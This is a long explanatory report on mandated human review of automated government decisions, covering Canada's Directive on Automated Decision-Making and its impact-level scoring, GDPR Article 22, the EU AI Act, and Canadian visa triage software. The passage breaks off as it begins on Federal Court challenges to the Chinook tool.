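# Mandated human review in automated government decisions: Canada, GDPR Article 22 and the EU AI Act

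## Automated public decisions and the reasons for requiring a person

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a person or a business. Governments use them to award benefits, screen visa applications, collect fines and estimate whether a suspect will reoffend. Some are elaborate statistical models, but many are if/then rules taken from a statute. Because a wrong decision can deprive someone of an income or the right to enter a country, some governments have adopted review mandates, which are binding rules that a person must take part in an automated decision, check it or be able to reverse it. Canada has one in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments. The European Union has two, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the human-oversight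 duties in the AI Act.

### One benefit claim, four arrangements

Suppose a woman loses her job and claims a housing benefit. Under full automation, the software compares the income on her form with the tax authority's records, applies the thresholds and issues the letter, and no official reads the claim. In a recommendation system, the software runs the same checks but, instead of issuing a letter, shows an official a line such as "refuse: probable undeclared income", which the official may accept or reject. In triage, the software sorts claims into streams that receive different amounts of human attention, but does not decide whether to grant the benefit. Her claim might get a quick check or sit for months with an investigator.

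The remaining arrangement, review after a complaint, is full automation unless someone objects. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student-finance agency worked after 1986. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Speeding fines were automated in a similar way in 1990. A camera photographed the number plate, a computer issued the fine, and an official first looked at the case when the driver appealed, which few did. The weakness is that officials see only the cases of people who noticed a mistake and knew how to object, and mistakes in the claimant's favour will hardly ever come up.

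How software is used in a decision affects which rules apply. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers both full and partial automation, so it applies even when software only prepares a recommendation, a score or a summary for an official. It covers triage when the software supplies the sorting criteria, but not when the software merely applies a legislated rule such as age or province of residence. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower and applies only to solely automated decisions, in which no person has any meaningful involvement.

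Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. By the early 1980s, before full automation arrived, Dutch student-grant officers were still formally responsible for every application, but Bovens and Zouridis report that in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Formally, the computer only made a recommendation, but it is hard to distinguish this arrangement from full automation. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, advises presuming automation wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and building the safeguards accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation,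 but frequently followed the score.

### What officials do with discretion

Administrative discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes. For example, a statute may require benefit claimants to be available for work, and an official has to decide whether a man who nurses a sick parent two days a week meets that condition.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of people in this position, including teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to cope with the workload, effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. Managers cannot simply remove this discretion, because many situations are too complicated to reduce to set procedures and the public wants compassion from its agencies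 as well as impartiality. More rules may not help either. American welfare regulations were so voluminous, and changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively.

Officials who take cases one at a time slow a policy down because reading, asking and checking take hours. They also learn things about a rule that the people who wrote it didn't know. American veterans' hospitals, for instance, could not treat outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors listed patients as awaiting admission anyway, and few of those patients were ever admitted. Lipsky infers that the doctors were quietly treating people according to need, and later events support him. After the hospitals introduced a proper outpatient programme, the pre-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved to the new programme.

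Sometimes officials decline to apply a policy. In the 1970s, New York State passed a law that imposed severe mandatory sentences on drug dealers. It also covered recovering addicts who occasionally sold a dose of their methadone, and the minimum sentence for them was life imprisonment. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, charged them with lesser offences that carried penalties he thought fitted what they had done. Expecting such resistance can also restrain a government. New York City officials planning to cut the welfare rolls rejected very short office hours, partly because caseworkers might go out and take applications in people's homes or on the street.

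Discretion can undermine good policies as well as soften harsh ones. To integrate its housing projects racially, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule in 1968 that staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to protect their traditional clientele of elderly white tenants. They coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, files went missing, and project managers hid vacancies or showed unwelcome applicants only the unsafe flats. The plan failed because staff had the same freedom that Kuh used to spare the methadone patients. Anyone who values human review as a check on government has to accept both effects.

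### From the caseworker to the system designer

Lipsky did not think society was ready to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines". Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis described large agencies that had already done much of that, and divided the change into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles the whole case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through a computer whose templates and decision trees leave little to decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases, and the remaining staff design the systems, manage production or answer the public's questions and complaints.

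The change removed both good and bad practices from the old student-grant office. Its officials knew many of their students and called them to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Because software does not make such personal judgments, Bovens and Zouridis see the system-level bureaucracy as a high point of rule by law, with almost no room for an individual official's whims.

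Discretion remains after automation, but it shifts to the people who design the system. They decide how to code a vague statutory term, which database supplies the income figure and which exceptions the program recognises. The designers of the Dutch student-finance system, for example, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected their interpretation. The new arrangement was also rigid. Before the reform, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing could get a reduced fine from the public prosecutor, but the law no longer permitted this afterwards.

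When a system's designer misreads a statute, the error affects every claimant rather than only those one caseworker handles, and a reviewer who opens one file at a time may never notice the pattern. Bovens and Zouridis propose remedies for both individual cases and system design. Hardship clauses, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess anyone's situation on request, resemble a review mandate. To check the designers, whom no caseworker can supervise, they propose publishing the decision trees and having parliament examine how agencies turn statutes into software. Their account rests mainly on two Dutch agencies that apply detailed rules to enormous numbers of similar cases, and they leave open whether teaching or policing will change in the same way.

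### Why require a person, and what it costs

The most common reason for requiring human review is that people catch errors. Software works from the facts its designers anticipated, so it may assess a housing benefit claim using a tax record that shows last year's salary. An official can phone the claimant to check. This is a good argument, but it depends on how well reviewers actually perform, and it would no longer hold if software made fewer mistakes than the people checking it. Human review also does not justify using bad software. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that a system that needs frequent human correction should not go into use at all.

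The arguments from dignity and the right to a hearing do not depend on error rates. Under the dignity argument, a person who could lose her home is owed another person's attention, even if the decision stays the same. A hearing gives her the chance to state her side and to argue that the rule fits her case badly. Bovens and Zouridis connect this with legitimacy, arguing that the law should let citizens start a discussion of the rules based on their own situation. Both arguments require a reviewer who listens, not one who only signs a printout.

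Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring a person than it seems. An official who makes a decision can give reasons and answer for them, which software cannot do, but an agency can also assign a junior employee to oversee the system and blame that employee when things go wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against using human involvement to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions.

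Requiring a person can also restrain the executive. A government that needs thousands of officials to carry out a policy needs some cooperation from them, and the New York cases show what happens when it doesn't get it. In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka makes the related point that sound implementation depends on front-line officials acting as sensible moral agents. Governments are understandably slow to cite restraint on their own power as a reason for requiring a person. The Canadian directive's stated aims are lower risk and more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions, and they don't include a check on the government.

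Human review also has drawbacks. It takes time, and the delay hurts claimants without income most. It is also expensive, since automation saves the most money when it replaces caseworkers. Extra staff may not clear the queue, because Lipsky found that demand for public services tends to rise to meet the supply. Reviewers will also treat similar cases differently, and some will be prejudiced.

Combining people and software can also work worse than using either alone. The EDPS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who warn of "the worst of both worlds", in which people slow the software down and their biases make it less consistent, while its speed leaves them no room for judgement. Early research on expert systems in public agencies, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, found that most errors occurred where the software supported only part of a decision, because officials relied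 on it too heavily. Where it supported the whole decision, legal quality rose strongly.

### Five tests for meaningful review

Whether the benefits of a mandate outweigh these drawbacks depends on what the reviewer can do. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both EU laws address human oversight but do not adequately address its quality. Regulators have begun to fill this gap with practical guidance, including *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) from the Dutch data protection authority (AP). This work supports five tests for a reviewer: authority to change the outcome, information about the case and the output, time, competence, and freedom from penalty for disagreeing. A public body could fail one of these practical tests without breaking any law.

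Of the requirements for meaningful human review, authority is the easiest to fake. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school-leavers' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A reviewer with authority can change the result in an individual case and, ideally, stop the whole system if they suspect a general fault.

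The reviewer also needs to know the claimant's circumstances and why the software produced its output. An official who sees "refuse: probable undeclared income" without the tax record behind it can only agree or guess. The EDPS recommends a plain-language summary of the reasoning for each decision under review and a confidence score for the system.

Time matters just as much, and officials were short of it before computers. Lipsky cites an observer who found that one American court handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. The EDPS suggests limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other duties during review. A competent reviewer has to know the field, in this case housing benefit, and how the software tends to fail. Training should cover automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS also suggests that agencies periodically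 test how well reviewers decide without the software.

An organisation can pass the other four tests and still fail the test of freedom from penalty. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. But management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees passed them through without proper review. Such quotas can discourage reviewers from overriding the system even if nobody threatens them with dismissal. The EDPS wants agencies to track how often reviewers override the system, which should expose rubber-stamping, but a manager could also use that figure to single out the reviewers who disagree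 most.

Canada's directive is executive policy, which the government issues to its own departments and can change without the legislature, while the GDPR and the EU AI Act are legislation. The Canadian duties vary with a system's impact level. A scored questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, assigns each system one of four levels.

| Regime | Legal form | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What the person must do |
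|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Executive policy | About 97 federal institutions | A system makes or supports an administrative decision about a client | At impact levels III and IV, intervene at set points and make the final decision; at levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement |
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU regulation | Public and private bodies that control the processing of personal data | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception allows full automation; where the exception is contract or consent, intervene if the person affected asks |
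| EU AI Act, human-oversight duties | EU regulation | Providers, which develop or supply high-risk AI systems, and deployers, which use them | The system belongs to a category the Act treats as high-risk | Monitor the system in use, with the ability to disregard, override or stop it |

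## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and its four impact levels

Canada ties human involvement to the harm a system could do. Before launching a system, a federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which assigns it an impact level. The software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but an official must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes management rules for the federal government, gave departments a year to comply. The Secretariat at first planned to review the text every six months. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) lengthened the interval to two years and extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening. The next revision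 came in 2025. The Secretariat's page on a government wiki, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, records a consultation that ran until 8 January 2025, with publication planned for late spring. The Secretariat's draft for that consultation, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), sets the proposed wording beside the 2023 text.

### Which systems the directive covers

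The Directive applies to a system only if it meets all five conditions in the Government of Canada's scope guide. The system must be used by one of the roughly 97 institutions that count as federal departments, and the department must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020. It must play a part in an administrative decision and replace or assist someone's judgment. It must also affect real clients, which excludes research and laboratory tests but includes a small pilot whose results count.

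An administrative decision is one that an official makes under powers from Parliament or the Crown and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting a traveller, approving a drug and appointing a public servant. Opening an investigation into a person's conduct also counts, which is important because software often selects people for investigation without deciding anything else about them. The person affected does not have to be Canadian or live in Canada, so the directive also protects a visa applicant in Lagos.

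The directive does not distinguish between types of technology, so it treats a list of if/then rules the same way as a neural network if the rules stand in for human judgment. For example, if caseworkers in a housing benefit office believe from experience that frequent changes of address suggest fraud, and a programmer turns this belief into a rule that flags claims, the directive applies because the software now uses the rule in their place. The directive also applies to a program that compares a claimant's stated income with other records and shows an official the result, since the guide lists data matching as a covered activity. It does not cover a chatbot that points people to a government website or a program that only checks whether an applicant has filled in every field.

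### The gaps

The most significant gap is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits. It is one of the federal bodies with the most contact with the public, but its governing statute places it outside the directive, so it has no duty to complete an AIA. Invest in Canada Hub is outside for a similar reason. The Canadian Armed Forces do not count as a department, although National Defence does. The 2023 text also excluded officers who answer to Parliament rather than to ministers, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

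National security systems are also excluded, under the broader policy that gives the directive its authority. The scope guide still advises departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can, leaving out only those that could reasonably be expected to injure national security. It suggests that a department could sometimes publish an AIA for such a system, because the form avoids sensitive details. But this is only advice, and the guide describes the category as broad, with systems of very different levels of risk.

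The directive applies to older systems, such as one bought in 2018, only once a department significantly modifies them, for example by upgrading their analytical functions, using them on a new group of clients or lending them to another service. Security patches and routine maintenance do not count, nor does retraining a model if it has no significant effect on how the system works. The exclusion for retraining is doubtful, because a model retrained on new data can work in the same way as before and still lead to different people being refused. The department itself judges whether a change is significant.

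Software that applies a straightforward legislated rule, such as a minimum age, is also outside the Directive. Checking a birth date takes no judgment, so requiring human judgment would add little. Many statutory rules are less clear than an age limit, as the Dutch dispute over student travel expenses showed. A department that wrongly regards a rule as straightforward will conclude that it needs no AIA, and nobody outside the department may ever check that conclusion.

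A department can request an exception to the directive, but it must name the requirement it cannot meet and explain why. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project (a senior civil servant) and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a central body that examines the government's technology projects and can grant the exception.

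### How a system gets its level

A department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) twice, once at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. It then publishes the result on the Open Government Portal. The Government of Canada's page on the tool recommends a team from several disciplines, because the questions range from software design to the needs of clients. After launch, the department must review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever it changes what the system does.

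The October 2025 version of the page describes 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 75. The examples below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example of what the department must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Is the project under intense public scrutiny or often in litigation? |
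| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a non-automated alternative if the system fails for a long time? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the process be difficult to interpret or explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern social assistance, immigration or policing? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the effects of the decision be reversed, and how long could they last? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Will the system use personal information? |
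| Consultations (mitigation) | 4 | 10 | Did the department consult the clients whom the system will affect most? |
| De-risking (mitigation) | 37 | 65 | Does the department log the occasions when staff override the system? |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the points from the six risk areas to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, which is 60 points out of 75, take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise leave it alone. The result is the current score.
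3. Divide the current score by 169 and find the band. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

The questions about data carry more points than the questions about how the decision affects people. The impact and decision areas together are worth 60 points, or 35.5% of the total, which is well within Level II. A system with the highest possible score on every question about its consequences would need another 27 points for its data, its technology or the circumstances of the project to reach Level III. A system with such grave effects will usually handle personal information and get some of those points. Still, a simple program that makes harsh and irreversible decisions could end up at a lower level than its consequences suggest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes irreversible and perpetual effects as typical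 of Level IV.

Missing information can also lower the score. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, it treats an unknown risk as a small one, so a department can get a lower score by not finding out the answer. The average risk question is worth about 2.6 points, so two unknown answers could move a system that would score 88 with full information from Level III to Level II. Some questions in the 2025 version do offer "unsure" as an answer and ask for an explanation, including the one on whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination.

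The department assesses its own system, and outside experts check the assessment only from Level II upwards. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer should begin by comparing the AIA's answers with the available evidence and confirming the level. If the answers need correcting, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. This check is sensible, but if a department underestimates the risks enough to place its system in Level I, no peer reviewer will see the mistake. The Secretariat, or a member of the public who reads the published form, would then have to catch it.

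### How mitigation points can remove the human decision

A system with a raw score of 90 has 53.3% of 169 points, which places it in Level III, where an official must make the final decision. If the department has 59 mitigation points, the score stays at 90. With one more point, for a total of 60, the tool deducts 15%, or 13.5 points, and the score falls to 76.5. That is 45.3%, which places the system in Level II, where the software may decide without direct human involvement.

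This happens for raw scores from 87 to 99, which are 13 of the 40 whole-number scores in the Level III band, or about a third. Level III begins at 51% of 169, or 86.19, so its lowest whole score is 87. The score after the deduction must be no more than 50% of 169, or 84.5. Since the deduction leaves 85% of the raw score, the raw score can be at most 84.5 divided by 0.85, or about 99.4.

The ends of the range are slightly uncertain because the published bands skip the fractions between 50% and 51%, and the page gives no rule for rounding. Depending on how the software handles those fractions, a score or two on either side of the range could also qualify. The number of mitigation points needed would change with the maximum, because the threshold is a percentage. If the Secretariat raised the maximum from 75 to 77, for instance, a department would need 62 points instead of 60 to get the deduction.

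The same thing happens at the other two boundaries.

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with the deduction | What the department no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 to 49 | II | I | Obtain a peer review |
| 87 to 99 | III | II | Have an official make the final decision |
| 129 to 149 | IV | III | Consult a second expert and get the Treasury Board's approval |

A department answers the mitigation questions before its project has an impact level, and the answers help to set that level. The level then determines the department's duties under the directive, such as peer review and staff training. Carrying out these duties doesn't change the level, as the tool's own page explains. The department can change it only by completing a new AIA with updated information.

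But the separation is only partial, because some of the duties also appear among the mitigation questions. Suppose the system with a raw score of 90 has 55 mitigation points at the design stage, which puts it at Level III. Over the next year the department trains its staff and completes a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for examining how a policy affects people of different sex, age, race or disability. The AIA asks about both, but they don't affect the level until the department reports them when it fills in the form again, as it must before launch. The new answers could then raise the mitigation score to 60 points and move the system to Level II.

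There is a reasonable case for the discount because it encourages departments to test their data, keep good records and set up a recourse process, all of which help the people affected. Its effect is also limited, since a 15% reduction can never move a system down more than one level, and a system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III with or without it.

The case against letting mitigation points lower the impact level is that the mitigation questions mostly concern records and procedures, which can't replace an official who looks at the file. Documenting its testing doesn't make the effects of a department's wrong refusal any easier to reverse. The department could even earn the 60 points without consulting anyone, because the de-risking questions alone are worth 65. At the design stage, many of the questions ask only what the department intends to do. Perhaps most strangely, a department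 gets credit for training staff about automation bias and logging their overrides, and those points can help remove the requirement that a member of staff make the decision.

If the discount is meant to encourage good practice, the Secretariat could keep it for duties such as training and documentation, and base the requirement for a human final decision on the raw score alone. An official would then still make the final decision in the example.

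### What each level requires

The table compares the 2023 text with the November 2024 draft. The central rule on human decisions is the same in both.

| Requirement | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement, Levels I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement | The same, but people take part in quality assurance and can override the system |
| Human involvement, Levels III and IV | People intervene at specific points and a human makes the final decision | The same, and people review the output for accuracy and appropriateness and can override it |
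| Peer review | None at Level I; at least one expert at Levels II and III; at least two at Level IV | The same, without the option of publishing the specifications in a journal instead |
| Notice | None at Level I; a plain-language notice from Level II, with a published description of the system at Levels III and IV | A plain-language notice at every level, with a pointer to the published explanation at Levels III and IV |
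| Explanation | A general published explanation at Level I; at higher levels, an explanation to the client with any refusal or regulatory action | The same structure, with more detail, including how officers used the system's output |
| Training | None at Level I; documentation at Level II; courses at Level III; recurring courses and proof of completion at Level IV | Training suited to each role at every level; recurring and more technical at Levels III and IV |
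| Approval to operate | None at Levels I and II; the deputy head at Level III; the Treasury Board at Level IV | The same, except that the assistant deputy minister approves systems at Levels I and II |

The draft is only a partly reliable guide to the amended directive. Some of its changes were adopted. For example, departments must now approve their AIAs as well as review and update them, which the 2023 text did not require. The two proposals that matter most for human review are harder to trace. One would require departments to record client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use the findings to correct problems. The other would let people override decisions at Levels I and II.

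The directive's numbering makes it likely that the duty to record overrides was adopted. In January 2025 the peer review guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) cited the peer review rule as subsection 6.3.5, and the current guide cites it as 6.3.7, so two new subsections must have been added before it. The rule on monitoring outcomes is still 6.3.2, so the additions come right after it, where the draft placed this duty. But the numbering does not show the new subsections' wording, and the draft would have moved peer review only to 6.3.6. There is no similar evidence that the override power at Levels I and II was adopted, so both proposals remain unconfirmed.

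The 2025 AIA includes a question about whether the department has a process for logging overrides. A department earns mitigation points for answering "yes", but it isn't required to have such a process. Without a log, a department may never notice if its Level III officials approve 40,000 recommendations in a year without changing any.

An override power would matter most to a claimant whom the software has refused at Level II. She gets an explanation and information about any available recourse, but the 2023 text does not create a new right to have a person look at the file. Unless the benefit has a good appeals process, her protection depends on whether staff can reopen the decision. The draft would also require recourse to be timely, effective and easy to use, which would help her more than a notice would.

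### How much the final decision guarantees

At Levels III and IV, an official must make the final decision, so the software's output can only be advice, and the department must build specific points for human intervention into the process. This satisfies the test of authority from the previous section, at least formally. However, the 2023 text does not define an intervention point, and an official who clicks "accept" after ten seconds has arguably made the final decision. The Dutch student-grant officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal might also have met this requirement.

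The draft's wording is better because it specifies that the official should check the output for accuracy and appropriateness. Checking appropriateness is more demanding, because the software can correctly apply its rules to the data and still produce a refusal that is inappropriate for a claimant whose circumstances the rules did not anticipate. The official therefore needs to know something about the claimant as well as the score.

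The training requirement partly meets the test of competence. The 2023 text required no training at Level I, and its requirements rose from documentation at Level II to recurring courses at Level IV. The draft would require training for everyone who develops, uses or manages a system or makes decisions with it. But neither version sets a minimum time for a case, limits an official's caseload or prevents a manager from imposing quotas. A department could therefore comply fully with the rule on final decisions and still leave its officials no time to question the software's output.

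The notice and explanation requirements help affected people find mistakes that officials missed. Under the 2023 rules, a Level I system needed no notice. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance workload system, for example, show a raw score of 30, Level I and no requirement for notice, peer review or Gender-based Analysis Plus. The draft would extend notice to such systems. It would also have departments tell refused clients which factors counted most and how officers used the output. This last item is useful because departments would have to disclose what their officials did, including when they simply accepted the system's recommendation.

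Peer review examines the system before launch, not individual cases, so it can catch design errors. The current guide suggests allowing one to three months and calls for reviewers with at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience. Reviewers should examine the points of human intervention as well as the data and the model. At Level IV, at least two experts must write independent reports. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before using the system.

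The reviewers are not fully independent of the department, which chooses them, signs an agreement with them and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that departments should deal with before signing. The department can also reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, and the guide recommends publishing that response but does not require it. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the response before the launch. The reviewers cannot stop the system from launching, though a critical review may embarrass the department into changing it.

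A Level III system cannot launch without approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, who may well want the savings expected from it. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. This makes ministers politically answerable for approving the riskiest systems, but it does not protect against a system that the government is determined to use.

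## Canadian visa triage and the directive's record in use

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) says it has published more Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) than any other federal body. One covers the software that sorts applications for visitor visas, officially called temporary resident visas. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the department began using the software in 2018 for online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated the models for both countries and added a third for all others.

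### One application from Lagos

Suppose a woman in Lagos applies online to visit her sister in Toronto for a month. She must be eligible, which mostly means convincing IRCC that she will leave Canada at the end of her stay. She must also be admissible, which involves security and criminal record checks.

The software starts with rules written by experienced officers. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, explained in a brief to Parliament that these "officer rules" pick out complex applications and send them to an officer without processing by the statistical model. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* reports, based on files released under access-to-information law, that IRCC's Beijing office wrote the rules for the Chinese applications using statistics, historical data and industry trends.

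If the officer rules don't remove her application, the software applies "model rules". To create them, analysts gave a program past applications and their outcomes. The program tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics to find those that reliably went with approval or refusal. It produced a decision tree, a series of either/or questions that divide applicants into smaller and smaller groups. One group might be people who have visited Canada before, own a home and have a steady job. If officers approved nearly everyone in that group, the pattern can become a rule for approving new applicants who fit it.

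The model sorts applications into tiers of low, medium and high complexity. If the woman's application is in the lowest tier, the software approves her eligibility, and an officer then checks her admissibility and makes the final decision. In the other tiers, an officer assesses both.

For applicants in the lowest tier, an officer makes the final decision but is mainly left with background checks, because the software has already settled in the applicant's favour whether they will go home after their visit. That question is a matter of judgment, and doubts about it led to the refusals in at least four of the court cases described below. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other programmes in which software makes the final approval decision on some applications: electronic travel authorisations, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get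 before flying, and emergency travel for Ukrainians.

Rules learned from past decisions can also preserve past mistakes. If officers used to doubt young, single Nigerians more than the evidence justified, few of these applicants would match an approval rule, and the rest would keep going to the slower streams. IRCC says that experts vet the rules for discriminatory effects. Its public descriptions of the technology are not entirely consistent. The 2026 briefing states that IRCC does not use "intelligent automation", meaning AI that learns and makes decisions, but *Q-1772* (2023), IRCC's reply to a question in Parliament, lists the visitor visa triage as using AI.

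### What the published results leave out

IRCC published the AIA for the visitor visa triage in January 2022, with an impact level of II, so the directive required a peer review but not a human final decision. The peer review is rather weak evidence. The National Research Council, a federal research body, wrote it in 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything the directive requires. The reviewers also could not have checked the answers in the 2022 assessment or examined the model IRCC had since added for the rest of the world.

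IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the system makes eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster. IRCC spent about $15 million on advanced analytics over five years, mostly on salaries, hardware and software. The briefing doesn't give the number of applications the software has approved, so the total saving is unclear.

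It also describes a quality check in which officers fully review a certain percentage of the applications that the software found eligible. IRCC gives neither the percentage nor the results. The most useful figure would be how often officers disagreed with the software, but even a low rate would show only that the software rarely approves people whom officers would refuse. The check does not cover applicants whom the software should have approved but left in a slower stream, and they have more reason to complain than people it wrongly approved.

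### Why only officers refuse

IRCC states that none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal to an officer. This appears to be the department's own choice. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, as IRCC describes it, permits electronic systems, including automated ones, to make a decision or determination, and that description does not limit the permission to approvals. Neither the Act nor the directive's Level II rules would clearly stop IRCC from automating refusals of visitor visas, although a changed system would need a new AIA and might get a higher level.

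There are good reasons to automate only approvals. A mistaken approval doesn't hurt the applicant, while a mistaken refusal could make her miss a wedding or a funeral. A refused applicant can also go to court, where the government has to defend its reasons, and an officer's reasons are easier to defend than a branch of a decision tree. Automating approvals also saves officers time on the simplest applications, which they would probably have approved anyway.

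The arrangement still treats applicants unequally. Those in the lowest tier get a faster decision and avoid an officer's doubts about whether they will go home. Everyone else faces those doubts, and a person may be in that group only because the old data had too few similar applicants to support a rule.

The software could also make a refusal more likely without recommending one. Suppose officers working without software would approve 70 out of 100 applications. The software now approves the eligibility of the 40 easiest, so officers fully assess the other 60, of which they would have approved 30. The approval rate among the files they fully assess has fallen from 70% to 50%, although the pool of applicants is the same. An officer who sees this every day may become more suspicious, even if she doesn't know each file's tier. Meurrens Law suggests that knowing the tier might sway her further.

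IRCC is aware of this risk and trains officers not to treat an application as a likely refusal just because the software did not approve it. For visitor records, which let people already in Canada extend their stay, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* states that officers still approve most of the applications that the software passes to them. This is reassuring, but officers might have approved even more without the sorting, so it may still influence their decisions.

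Approval rates for each tier, which Meurrens Law obtained for the period up to January 2020, can't settle the question either. The model assigns tiers partly according to how officers treated similar applications, so the rates should differ even if officers ignore the tiers. A proper test would assign comparable files to officers at random, show the tier on only some of them, and compare the refusal rates. IRCC could also mix some low-tier files into the ordinary queue without telling the officers, which would be a small change because it already sends some of these files for full review. Without such a test, it is plausible but unproven that the stream influences officers' decisions.

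IRCC has taken more care with its fraud detection software, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. The tool looks for patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud, such as forged documents, and the department uses these patterns to find new applications that may need verification. Staff in a separate risk assessment unit receive a summary of the tool's output and decide whether to verify anything. The officers who decide individual applications receive the results of these checks, but IRCC does not share the tool's output with them directly. This is meant to prevent officers from refusing applicants merely because the software flagged them. The software still influences whose documents get a closer look.

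### Chinook

Many officers also use Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC developed in 2018 to handle growing numbers of temporary resident applications. It displays information from the department's main case system in a spreadsheet, with columns for details such as age and marital status. Officers can view many applications on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches. They can also open the original documents, and Chinook displays a reminder at startup that using it does not replace reading them.

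IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions. This is probably true, but the tool can still affect how carefully an officer reads an application. An officer who reads only the spreadsheet row learns that an applicant is 38, married and self-employed, but misses her letter explaining why she wants to travel. Chinook also supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can edit. These make refusals quicker to write, which somewhat weakens the protection applicants get from having an officer decide.

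Because Chinook dates from 2018, the directive would cover it only if IRCC has significantly modified it since April 2020. The Government of Canada page on IRCC's technology lists an AIA as "in progress" for a processing aid, apparently Chinook, that gathers application information into one spreadsheet.

### The Federal Court and the officer's decision

Several people whose applications IRCC refused have gone to the Federal Court to challenge the use of Chinook. The court reviews whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the process fair. If not, it can send the application to another officer, but it does not decide whether the applicant should get a visa or permit.

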